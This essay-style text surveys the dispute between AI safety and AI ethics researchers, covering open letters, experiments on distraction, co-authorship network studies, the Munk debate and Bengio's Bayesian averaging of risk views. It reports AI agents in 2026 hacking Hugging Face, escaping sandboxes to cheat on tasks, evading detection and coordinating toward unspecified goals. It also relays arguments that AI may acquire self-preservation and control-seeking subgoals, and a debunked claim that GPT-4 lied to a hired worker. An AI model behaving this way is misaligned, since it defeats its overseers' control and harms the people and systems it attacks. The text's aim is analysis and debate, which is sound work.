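The accusation of neglect was partly unfair. The letter's signatories had asked whether machines should flood the news with propaganda and take over people's jobs, and they wanted audits and legal liability for harm. They did not mention discrimination or the low-paid workers who label data and filter outputs.

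On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, counted more than 350 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The statement proposed no policy, which made it easy for people who favoured different policies to sign but left unclear what they meant to do. A reply published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), argued that the company leaders who signed should shut down their data centres at once if they thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. In a tweet that CJR quoted, Bender mocked "AI bros" who shout about a monster to distract everyone from data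 theft and pollution, and proposed to unmask them as Scooby-Doo would.

*Nature* joined in that June with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called existential-risk narratives fearmongering and compared them to a magician's sleight of hand. The philosopher Huw Price replied in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He relied on the risk-management rule that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He offered the airlines' rate of roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might end the species. By this standard, even an editor who is 99% sure that the danger is imaginary should not dismiss it. Price also thought it reckless to question the motives of leading scientists without comparable expertise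 on the other side.

Price's rule is a good reason to keep the danger on the agenda. It helps less in deciding how much time and money to take from other problems, which was closer to the editors' complaint. Price himself advised working on both kinds of risk together. In their *Time* article *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023), who were among those worried about the danger, also wanted to discuss both.

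Some of the most prominent scientists worried about AI did rank existential risk above present harms. Hinton told *Rolling Stone* that digital intelligence replacing humans was a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. Tegmark told the broadcaster Democracy Now! that once everyone is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) quotes both men as evidence that AI safety discounts harm to Black people. One can accept Hinton's ranking and still think that discrimination deserves a great deal of work, but people who had spent years working on it understandably took such remarks as dismissive.

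Some of the criticism was cruder. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes critics who attribute malign intent to the founding figures of AI safety, and others who dismiss ethics researchers as "AI capability deniers" busy with non-technical problems.

### The argument that extinction talk distracts

Most of the critics shared one claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. They usually stated it in an interview or an opinion piece and moved on. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, rebuilt it as an argument with two premises:

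1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI; it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they ask to regulate themselves; it lets AI companies frame public debate around future risks; and it leads politicians to aim their bills at future AI.
2. If it has those effects, it distracts from addressing the real harms that AI causes today.

The conclusion that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms follows if both premises are true, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt both. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry about existential risk. Executives dominate policy discussions in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy typically played down risks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several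 bills on current problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses.

They dispute the second premise, arguing that attention is not always fixed. A person who starts to worry about one danger from AI may notice others. They point to Google searches on AI ethics, which held steady or grew, and to continued funding for ethics organisations. They concede that some trade-offs are real. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data makes sense on some views of present risk but could be useless against a superintelligence.

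Risto Uuk, one of Swoboda's co-authors, works at the Future of Life Institute. That is no reason to reject their analysis, though they interpret some cases generously. For example, the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 emphasised existential risk, and they excuse this by saying that international meetings naturally take up global problems.

Growth in the attention paid to present harms doesn't refute the argument that talk of extinction draws attention away from them, because attention might have grown more without that talk. Suppose a foundation gave ethics organisations $10 million in 2022 and $12 million in 2024. If it would have given $15 million in 2024 had nobody mentioned extinction, the talk cost those organisations $3 million that year, even though their income rose. If it would have given $11 million, the talk helped them. Nobody can look up what the foundation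 would have given. For some questions, though, researchers can make the comparison by experiment, showing extinction talk to some people and not to others.

### Experiments on public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online with a total of 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a catastrophic threat, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style consistent across topics.

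Participants then rated AI's *capability* to cause various outcomes, the *likelihood* of those outcomes within ten years, and the size of their *impact*. Headlines about catastrophe raised the capability rating for catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction argument is right, the same headlines should lower people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
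|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | first | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | third | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | third | +0.07 | 0.71 |

A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests a few will look significant by luck. Six of the seven changes are in the opposite direction from what the distraction argument predicts, though most are too small to distinguish from zero. The exception, the fall in perceived impact in the second experiment, has a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and it did not recur in the larger third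 experiment. The paper's title is therefore a bit stronger than its text, where Hoes and Gilardi report no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

Participants in every group also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. This is consistent with *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which tested messages on 1,063 people and found that public concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Someone who fears extinction and wants public support for regulation may win more of it by talking about present harms.

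The finding favoured the safety researchers, but one of them was annoyed by how it was presented. In a tweet about the paper, Hoes contrasted current threats with "sci-fi doom". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted the result but called her phrase "beyond obnoxious".

Reading five headlines once is weaker exposure than years of news coverage. The rating scales also let people worry more about every risk at once, but a legislature with a full calendar cannot give every risk more time. The critics were mainly concerned about grants, laws and researchers' choice of topic, and neither the experiments nor the philosophical analysis measured what would have happened to these without the talk of extinction.

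Silva used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their main subject. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. This large shift doesn't show that safety displaced ethics, because the conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, and ethics could have lost its lead without any fall in the number of ethics papers. The gap between 11% and 78% is also partly due to Silva's definitions, which class a paper as ethics if it is mainly about harm to people. The definitions explain less well why only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race.

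The critics have a better example in company policy. AI developers publish frameworks that state which dangerous abilities would oblige them to add safeguards or stop. According to Silva, most of these frameworks cover weapons, hacking and loss of control but don't require either response to discrimination, however widespread. Nvidia and Cohere are exceptions. Again, it is unknown whether the other companies would have included discrimination if nobody had talked about extinction, and they might have published no frameworks at all.

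### Who writes papers with whom

If the quarrel has divided the research itself, lists of authors might show it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at four conferences on machine learning, five on language processing and three on ethics or trustworthy AI. They searched the papers for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "predictive policing". A language model then removed papers not mainly about either field, leaving 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

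Each paper's score is its number of safety terms divided by its total number of safety and ethics terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term scores 0.75. The 2,874 papers that scored 1 were classed as pure safety, the 2,959 that scored 0 as pure ethics, and the 609 in between as mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored each author in the same way, by combining the author's papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written a paper together.

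Homophily, measured here as the share of links that join two people from the same group, was 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

These numbers mean little without knowing what chance would produce. The three percentages fit together if, for every 100 links between the groups, there are 277 within safety and 214 within ethics:

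- 277 ÷ (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- 214 ÷ (214 + 100) = 68.2%
- (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100) = 83.1%

Safety researchers hold 654 of the 1,182 ends of these 591 links (two for each of the 277 links within safety and one for each of the 100 links between the fields), or 55.3%. Ethics researchers hold the other 44.7%. If people chose co-authors without regard to field, about 51% of links would join two researchers from the same field (0.553² + 0.447²). The actual homophily of 83% is 32 percentage points higher. Links between the fields make up 17% of the network, about a third of the 49% expected by chance.

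That is a substantial separation, but the calculation has no separate category for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network. It must either omit them or assign each one to a side. It probably assigns them, because a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together. Their joint paper would have counted towards both scores, making at least one of them mixed. Either way, half of the people who publish regularly in these fields have used the vocabulary of both. A few shared terms are enough to make someone mixed, so this does not prove that the fields are in harmony, but it fits poorly with the "deeply insular structure" that Roytburg and Miller describe.

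They also report that the connections between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains between safety and ethics researchers, and the top 5% lie on 88.1%. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors, homophily rose to 90.7%. As a check, they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and left the links alone. The top 1% still lay on 52.9% of the chains and the top 5% on 86.4%. Most of the dependence on a few people therefore arises because some researchers write with a great many others, so that most routes through the network pass through them, and not because of the division between safety and ethics.

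The distances between people are similarly ambiguous. Five or fewer co-authorship links connect a safety researcher to an ethics researcher in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected this closely, so by this measure an ethics researcher is, on average, slightly closer to the safety researchers than to other ethics researchers.

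Ordinary specialisation could explain much of the separation, since sorting papers by vocabulary separates topics at least as well as it separates camps. Roytburg and Miller blame social and institutional barriers because the topics overlap. Safety researchers who study interpretability and ethics researchers who study transparency, for example, both want to know why a model gave a particular answer. A good test would compare safety and ethics with two specialisms of similar size that have no quarrel, such as machine translation and computer vision. If those two also had a homophily of 83%, the separation could be explained without hostility. Yearly figures would also help, since a rise after the spring of 2023 would suggest that the letters did damage, but a single figure for 2020 to 2025 can't show a rise. The study also excludes preprints and company reports, where much safety research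 appears.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for hostility in the text of papers. They gathered 1,775 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from laboratories' websites, and had a language model score how far each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two. They classified 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement". Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged the other field without really engaging with it, 59 tried to establish common ground, and 32 attacked it. Ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to attack the other field.

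Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but they give the lowest score to any paper that never mentions the other field. Someone measuring the error rate of a face-recognition system has no particular reason to bring up superintelligence. Their count does show that open hostility is rare in research papers, appearing in less than 1% of them. The two fields seem much angrier in the letters and tweets of 2023 than in their papers.

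### Tufekci's keynote and joint work since

On 2 December 2025 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gave a keynote to nearly 10,000 people at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. In the abstract, *Are We Having the Wrong Nightmares About AI?*, she argues that optimists and pessimists make the same mistake by waiting for AGI as the pivotal moment. Societies rely on some things being difficult. A careful letter of application used to show that the applicant had made an effort, and a video used to show that something had happened. A machine that can easily fake both destroys their value as proof, even if it never matches a human mind. Tufekci calls such a machine "Artificial Good-Enough Intelligence".

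Tufekci's complaint resembles the replies of 2023, but Gebru and colleagues objected that the letter exaggerated what AI could do, while her argument depends on AI working rather well. She is also more willing to accept that other risks matter. The research group behind the argument, the AI and Society Lab at Princeton, grants that many risks of powerful AI "deserve attention", but it considers the urgent problem to be chatbots designed to keep people talking for the sake of advertising.

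An audience member objected that the immediate risks Tufekci raised, such as addiction to chatbots, were already known. Tufekci replied that she did not see people discussing them: "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They're Creating* takes the exchange from a report by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*. Reisner had a similar complaint about Bengio, who warned at the conference that people might one day use AI to sway public opinion but did not mention the fake videos already in circulation.

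Some evidence supported the objector. Two months earlier, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had given a keynote at another conference that covered both kinds of risk. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) describes at length a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversation with ChatGPT. Silva's finding that 11% of safety papers mention direct harm to society is broader evidence than one talk, and it supports Tufekci.

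Carlini, who is open about working for a company that builds the models, compares the two camps to protesters outside a coal-fired power station. The neighbours complain about soot, people from further away fear climate change, and a third group defends the coal. He thinks the first two groups should be allies. But closing the power station would satisfy both of them, while few measures on AI would satisfy both camps. For example, a pause in training larger models would leave a biased hiring tool in use, and an audit of hiring tools would not reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

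Some joint work exists. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI includes both fields, although Roytburg and Miller, who wrote their study for its members, observe that its call for papers still puts the two in separate tracks. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) examines experts' views on research with human participants across both fields. The Future of Life Institute has also changed its emphasis. Its Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 warns of power concentrated in unaccountable institutions, a concern close to one that Gebru and colleagues had accused the institute of ignoring three years earlier.

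The quarrel continues nonetheless. Silva's November 2026 paper repeats an argument by Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres that traces much of AI safety's intellectual ancestry to eugenics. Few safety researchers would recognise themselves in that description, and few would probably accept it as a starting point for discussion.

### Collaboration as a remedy

Roytburg and Miller want the camps to collaborate deliberately. They propose shared tests that would require a model both to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards and to treat groups of people fairly. They want conferences where reviewers from both fields judge the same papers. They also want the fields to exchange methods. Researchers could use interpretability tools to help find the source of a model's bias, and draw on ethics researchers' experience of consulting the public to help decide which human values a model should follow.

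Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish between bringing together communities, worldviews and problems. They argue only for bringing together problems, since the other two may be neither feasible nor desirable. Separate communities can pursue separate ideas without compromising them for a partner. The bandit models lend this some support, as long as researchers in each field still read and believe the other field's results.

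Nobody has shown that joint teams of safety and ethics researchers produce better work than separate ones. A funder could test this by paying both kinds of team to work on the same problems and asking reviewers to judge the results without knowing which team produced them. It is also unclear how much collaboration harms researchers socially or professionally. Roytburg and Miller describe serious social and professional consequences for crossing the divide, but they measured only links between authors. The large number of mixed authors suggests that many people face few such consequences, at least if they keep to technical subjects and avoid the argument over priorities.

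Silva's work points to a further obstacle. If safety researchers have more money and political influence, they may set the terms of any partnership and treat ethics as a minor concern. That danger is smallest where neither field can solve the problem alone. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from helping with weapons might also refuse innocent questions more often when people ask them in a minority dialect. Safety researchers can test whether the filter blocks help with weapons, and ethics researchers can find out whom it wrongly refuses.

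## Hinton, Bengio and LeCun after 2023

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for work that revived neural networks. LeCun had worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s, and in 2023 he still called both men friends. By then Hinton and Bengio thought AI might destroy humanity, while LeCun thought the idea was science fiction. All three had helped invent the methods and could try the same chatbots, so ignorance is a poor explanation for their disagreement.

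### Hinton leaves Google

Hinton joined Google in 2013, when it bought his company for $44 million, and left ten years later at 75. On 1 May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work. He said he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that if he hadn't done it, somebody else would have (also quoted in Fortune, 2023). He called Google a "proper steward" of the technology and, according to *Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*, tweeted that the company had acted responsibly. He said he had left to talk freely about the dangers of AI.

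At a conference reported by MIT Sloan, Hinton said he had long thought computer models were less powerful than the brain, but now thought digital networks had an advantage that brains lack. People pass on what they know through speech, at about 39 bits per second. Identical copies of a digital network can each study different material and then directly share what they have learned. On this argument, a machine that worked on the same principles as human intelligence would not stop at the human level. Hinton said he had "suddenly switched" his views. He told Lazarus (2023), in *The godfather of AI*, that he had been unable to sleep for months.

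In June, LeCun told the Canadian news site The Hub that Hinton, an old friend, had gone through "some sort of epiphany". According to LeCun, Hinton used to think human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away, now thought it was perhaps 20, and had suddenly started to worry about consequences that other people had been considering for years. Hinton may have learned something new about the machines, as he believed, and also have come late to an old question, as LeCun thought.

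### How Bengio changed his mind

On 31 May 2023 the BBC ran a headline that Bengio felt "lost" over his life's work, though he had not said so. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay of August 2023, he complained about the headline and said he had actually called the situation "challenging, emotionally speaking" for people who have built a career and an identity around doing good. He had been reconsidering whether his research still matched his values. "Lost" makes that sound like a breakdown, which would have suited anyone who already suspected that researchers worried about AI were unwell.

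The essay describes in unusual detail how Bengio changed his mind about his own field. He began research in 1986 and for most of his career thought of his work as pure science, too far from human abilities to be dangerous. In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about losing control of superhuman AI. He understood the argument "intellectually" but did not absorb what it meant for him. He favoured rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and he was glad that others were studying AI safety. Meanwhile he kept trying to give neural networks what psychologists call "system 2" abilities, meaning slow, deliberate reasoning.

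When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, Bengio immediately looked for its failures, and those he found suggested that deliberate reasoning was still a long way off. But he kept using the system, and within a month or two its successes impressed him more than its mistakes. Then GPT-4 reasoned better still, apparently because OpenAI had used more computing power and data rather than any new principle. Bengio had argued in print that such systems lacked essential ingredients, and he had spent more than two years on a method that might supply them. If the remaining gap was that small, he or someone like him might soon close it.

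In 2023, Bengio shortened his forecast for human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a list of objections and answers from the same year, he gave the same range with 95% confidence and said his earlier range had been 20 to 100 years. The differences are small, but they suggest that these figures are rough impressions.

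Bengio signed the pause letter in March 2023. He wrote that accepting what followed from his new view was harder, because it meant questioning the value of his work and his sense of being a good person. He thought often about his 20-month-old grandchild, and on some days wished he could brush the subject away. He told TIME it was like learning that he had been "building a bomb that's going to kill everyone". The change carried fairly little material risk for him, and less than it would have for a junior researcher at an AI company, because he was a tenured professor who had never taken a job in industry. It also helped that Hinton, whom TIME calls his mentor, reached much the same conclusion separately within weeks.

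Bengio later judged himself more harshly. In an open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) says that before ChatGPT he fell into "motivated reasoning" and believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. In the 2023 essay, he mentions looking the other way, but he also gives ordinary reasons for his old view. The systems in his laboratory really were incompetent, and most of his colleagues thought human-level AI was remote. People remember their past reasons badly, and because Bengio now thinks the danger is urgent, he is likely to judge his earlier calm severely.

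### The Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023 the Munk Debates, a Toronto series, filled Roy Thomson Hall for a debate on the motion that AI research and development "poses an existential threat". Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Bengio and Max Tegmark in favour, with LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, is not the Margaret Mitchell who co-wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper. The moderator, Rudyard Griffiths, interviewed all four debaters for The Hub shortly before the debate.

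LeCun called safety "just another engineering problem". He argued that nobody had yet invented the design that would produce human-level AI, so asking how to make it safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930. Engineers would begin with systems less intelligent than people, keep them in a *sandbox* (a sealed-off computing environment) and improve them step by step. In his view, humans seek dominance because they evolved in social hierarchies. Orangutans did not, so they lack that urge, and nobody needs to build it into a machine. He expected criminals to have AI too, but thought the good people would be more numerous and have better AI. If safe AI proved impossible, he argued, people would not build it, just as they gave up on nuclear-powered cars.

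In his FAQ, Bengio addressed a nearly identical objection, about safety rules for aeroplanes before the Wright brothers, and admitted that he "used to think exactly like this". But ChatGPT had more than 100 million users by then, so AI was well past the equivalent of the first flight. Governments are also slow, and they could introduce licences, audits and reporting duties without knowing the final design. In the interview, he argued that AI could seek dominance without any inherited urge to do so. A system pursuing almost any goal will do better if it keeps running, so it may acquire self-preservation as a subgoal, and then control over its surroundings.

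The orangutan example doesn't address the objection about unwanted subgoals. To answer it, LeCun needed a way to specify goals that would prevent them from arising. He told Griffiths he had a potential solution but had not built it, so "we don't know if it works". About a minute later, he said he had a solution and was therefore not worried.

Tegmark described three ways in which AI might end humanity. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with human ones, or a murderous person might give orders to an obedient system. Competition could also displace people without any accident or malice. Companies that replaced their managers with AI would outcompete those that didn't, armies and governments would follow, and eventually people would be neither in charge nor economically useful. Tegmark was also dismayed by what he called "denialism" among researchers.

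Mitchell thought the press had exaggerated what AI could do. Newspapers had reported that GPT-4 hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker about why. She looked into it and found that a person had suggested using a hired worker and typed everything in, and that GPT-4 had no access to the web. She added that society has layers of protection against sudden shocks. She and LeCun argued the same side of the motion, but he expected machines to surpass people eventually, whereas she saw no evidence that they would become autonomous enough to replace people in the near future.

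Griffiths asked each of them which opposing argument they found most credible. LeCun conceded that language models like ChatGPT were "intrinsically unsafe" and would be dangerous if enlarging them were enough to make them as intelligent as humans, which he doubted. Mitchell named the danger of malicious users. Tegmark and Bengio, who were arguing for humility, talked about grounds for hope instead of naming an opposing argument. Griffiths had suggested regulation to both as a possible answer, which probably influenced their replies.

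Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they were willing to change their minds. Von Wendt (2023) reports in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system then broke down, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. The first figures shown after the debate were 61% to 39%, which the organisers later corrected to 64% to 36%. The opponents won because, under the rules of the series, the side that gains votes wins.

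Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions, but the two votes cannot establish that because they show only the net movement. If 10 people in every 100 had moved to the sceptics' side and 7 had moved the other way, the totals would have shifted by the same three points, although 17 people had changed their minds. No one outside the organisation knows how many people replied to the email, either. With 300 replies, chance alone could easily have moved the result by five points in either direction. The vote is decent evidence that most of the audience was worried both before and after the debate, but it is almost no evidence of who argued better.

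Von Wendt, who says he was on Bengio's side, had expected that side to win easily and blamed the outcome on the sceptics' familiar-sounding rules of thumb. One reader replied, "I'm as surprised by your summary as you were by the outcome." He thought LeCun and Mitchell had the best points, but he had heard them all before, so the debate moved him towards Bengio. Bengio corrected a number in the comments. Von Wendt had written that Bengio put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 50%, but that range was for the arrival of superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

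### Where the three stood in late 2026

Three years later their disagreement had grown, and LeCun's language had become much rougher. In September 2026 Hinton briefed American senators. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". Bengio had made the same argument in Toronto. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October Hinton joined 400 scientists calling for a global body to contain AI, and replied to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions. In November he told Booth (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton*, that humans might turn out to have been better off without AI. He also warned that AI could cause a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems.

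Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that tries to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany gave it 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In an October 2026 letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work", he asked those who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He said he was not judging those who stay, and accepted that they have access to information and resources that outsiders lack.

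LeCun had left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, and started a company, AMI Labs. In an interview for *Fortune* on 1 October, he said he was not worried "at all" about extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He called effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI, "super toxic" and a "complete disaster", and said its adherents in AI laboratories suffered from "paranoia". He called Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, "completely deluded" and later "crazy", and said that warnings from Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI were frightening the public. Hinton, by contrast, said he was pleased that Anthropic was warning people about its own technology (Kennedy, 2026, *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*).

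The two sides describe the same event differently. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that their sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio wrote that in the summer's incidents agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection and worked together towards goals "nobody had specified".

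Part of this disagreement is about words, since an agent that breaks into a company to score well on a test is in one sense doing what its operators asked. But Bengio had warned in 2023 that AI systems could develop unwanted subgoals while pursuing assigned goals, and such a break-in looks a lot like one. LeCun can fairly reply that better engineers would have prevented it. His earlier argument, however, relied on engineers keeping weak systems in sandboxes until the systems were safe, and by his own account the engineers at leading laboratories had failed to build decent sandboxes.

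LeCun had also bet in 2023 that language models of the kind then in use would disappear within five years, replaced by better designs. That bet runs until mid-2028. The leading systems were still language models in late 2026, but developers had trained them to reason and plan far better than the ones he was criticising, so people may disagree about whether he has lost. Hinton's warning of a blackout runs to the end of 2027. The outcomes would give some evidence about whose picture of the technology is more reliable, but neither would establish whether AI could cause extinction.

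The split may have helped the research. Bengio turned from making AI more capable to making it safe, while LeCun is trying to build something other than a language model, so the field has two well-funded alternatives to the main approach. In Zollman's model, having such alternatives is good for a field as long as each side believes the other's results, and calling people deluded presumably makes that less likely.

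### Averaging over rival views

In his essay, Bengio explains the disagreement with an idea from machine learning. Among the models under consideration, a *maximum likelihood* model is one that makes the observed data most probable. Several models can fit the data equally well and still disagree strongly about cases the data do not cover. For example, the line y = x and the curve y = x + (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) both pass through the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), because the curve's extra term is zero at all three. At x = 6, however, the line gives 6 and the curve gives 66. Someone who fits only one of the two will be confident about the value at x = 6, even though the three points do not justify that confidence.

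Bengio thinks that overconfident AI researchers agree fairly well about existing systems but have to extrapolate to systems that nobody has built. His Bayesian remedy is to keep every view that is "consistent with facts and logic", including views one dislikes, and average over them. If view i has weight wᵢ and implies a risk pᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the overall risk is Σwᵢpᵢ.

Take two views that explain today's AI equally well. One implies a 1% chance of catastrophe and the other implies 40%.

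| Weight on the 1% view | Weight on the 40% view | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.4% |
| 90% | 10% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 20.5% |
| 10% | 90% | 36.1% |

Averaging does make some difference here. A sceptic who grants a one-in-ten chance that the worried are right has to raise their estimate from 1% to about 5%. A worried person who makes the same concession goes only from 40% to 36%. Averaging therefore requires a proportionally larger revision from people who think the risk is tiny.

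But the answer ranges from 1.4% to 36.1% depending on the weights, which the evidence does not determine. Bayes' rule shifts weight only towards a view that made the evidence more probable, and these two views fit it equally well. People who start with weights of 90 to 10 or 10 to 90 therefore keep them. Two people can both follow Bengio's advice perfectly and still disagree by more than 30 percentage points.

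Giving each view equal weight does not solve the problem, because the result depends on how one counts the views. LeCun and Mitchell rejected the motion for different reasons. If they count as holding two views, at 1% each, and the worried side as holding one, at 40%, the average is 14%. If the sceptics instead count as holding one view and the worried side as holding two, one about misuse and one about rogue AI, each at 40%, the average is 27%. Bengio's proviso about facts and logic causes a similar problem, since excluding a view gives it a weight of zero. LeCun could say that sudden superintelligence fails the test, and Tegmark could say the same of the assurance that nobody would build anything dangerous.

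New evidence can change the weights if people holding the two views made different predictions about it. Suppose the worried researchers had put the chance of a serious breakout by AI agents before the end of 2026 at 60%, and the sceptics had put it at 20%. A breakout would triple the odds on the worried view, so someone who began at 50 to 50 would move to 75 to 25, and their average risk would rise from 20.5% to about 30%. LeCun would presumably say that he had expected leaky sandboxes all along, in which case the incident should not change anyone's weights. Neither man wrote down a probability in advance, so an outsider cannot check what either of them expected.

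The FAQ has a more useful version of the idea, in which Bengio asks people to judge four statements that all assume governments make no relevant change to regulation. In the table below, the middle column shows the judgements of an invented sceptic and the last column those of an invented worrier.

| Statement | Sceptic | Worrier |
|---|---|---|
| A: within 10 years, people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford | 50% | 80% |
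| B: if so, someone will deliberately give it a catastrophic goal | 10% | 80% |
| C: if A, someone's instructions will make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned | 10% | 50% |
| D: if A and either B or C, existing defences will still prevent a catastrophe | 90% | 45% |

The risk is the probability of A, times the probability that B or C happens, times the probability that the defences fail:

Risk = P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D))

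For the sceptic this is 0.5 × 0.19 × 0.1, or about 1%. For the worrier it is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.55, or about 40%. Bengio recommends averaging these products over many experts, which for this pair gives about 20%. Averaging their answers to each statement first and then multiplying would give only 13%, because it ignores that the same person is pessimistic at every step.

The worrier's total is about 42 times the sceptic's. Statement A accounts for a factor of only 1.6, misuse and misalignment together for 4.7, and the defences for 5.5. The two could discuss whether the good people's AI would protect everyone, as LeCun believes, instead of arguing about timelines. I think finding the crux this way is more useful than taking the average, which both of them would reject anyway.

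### Caution in claims and caution in action

Bengio adds a distinction, which he credits to the political scientist Allan Dafoe, between two views of what it means to be conservative. In 1939 the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative course was to play the possibility down, while Szilard thought it was to assume that the reaction would happen and take every precaution.

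They were answering different questions, one about whether a catastrophe will happen and the other about whether to take precautions. If a chain reaction has a 10% chance of happening, a scientist would be reckless to announce that it will happen, but could reasonably take precautions if the damage would be bad enough, as in Price's argument about airline accidents. So a researcher can refuse to predict catastrophe and still support strong safeguards without contradiction. Some of the hostility between the camps comes from treating a proposed safeguard as a prediction.

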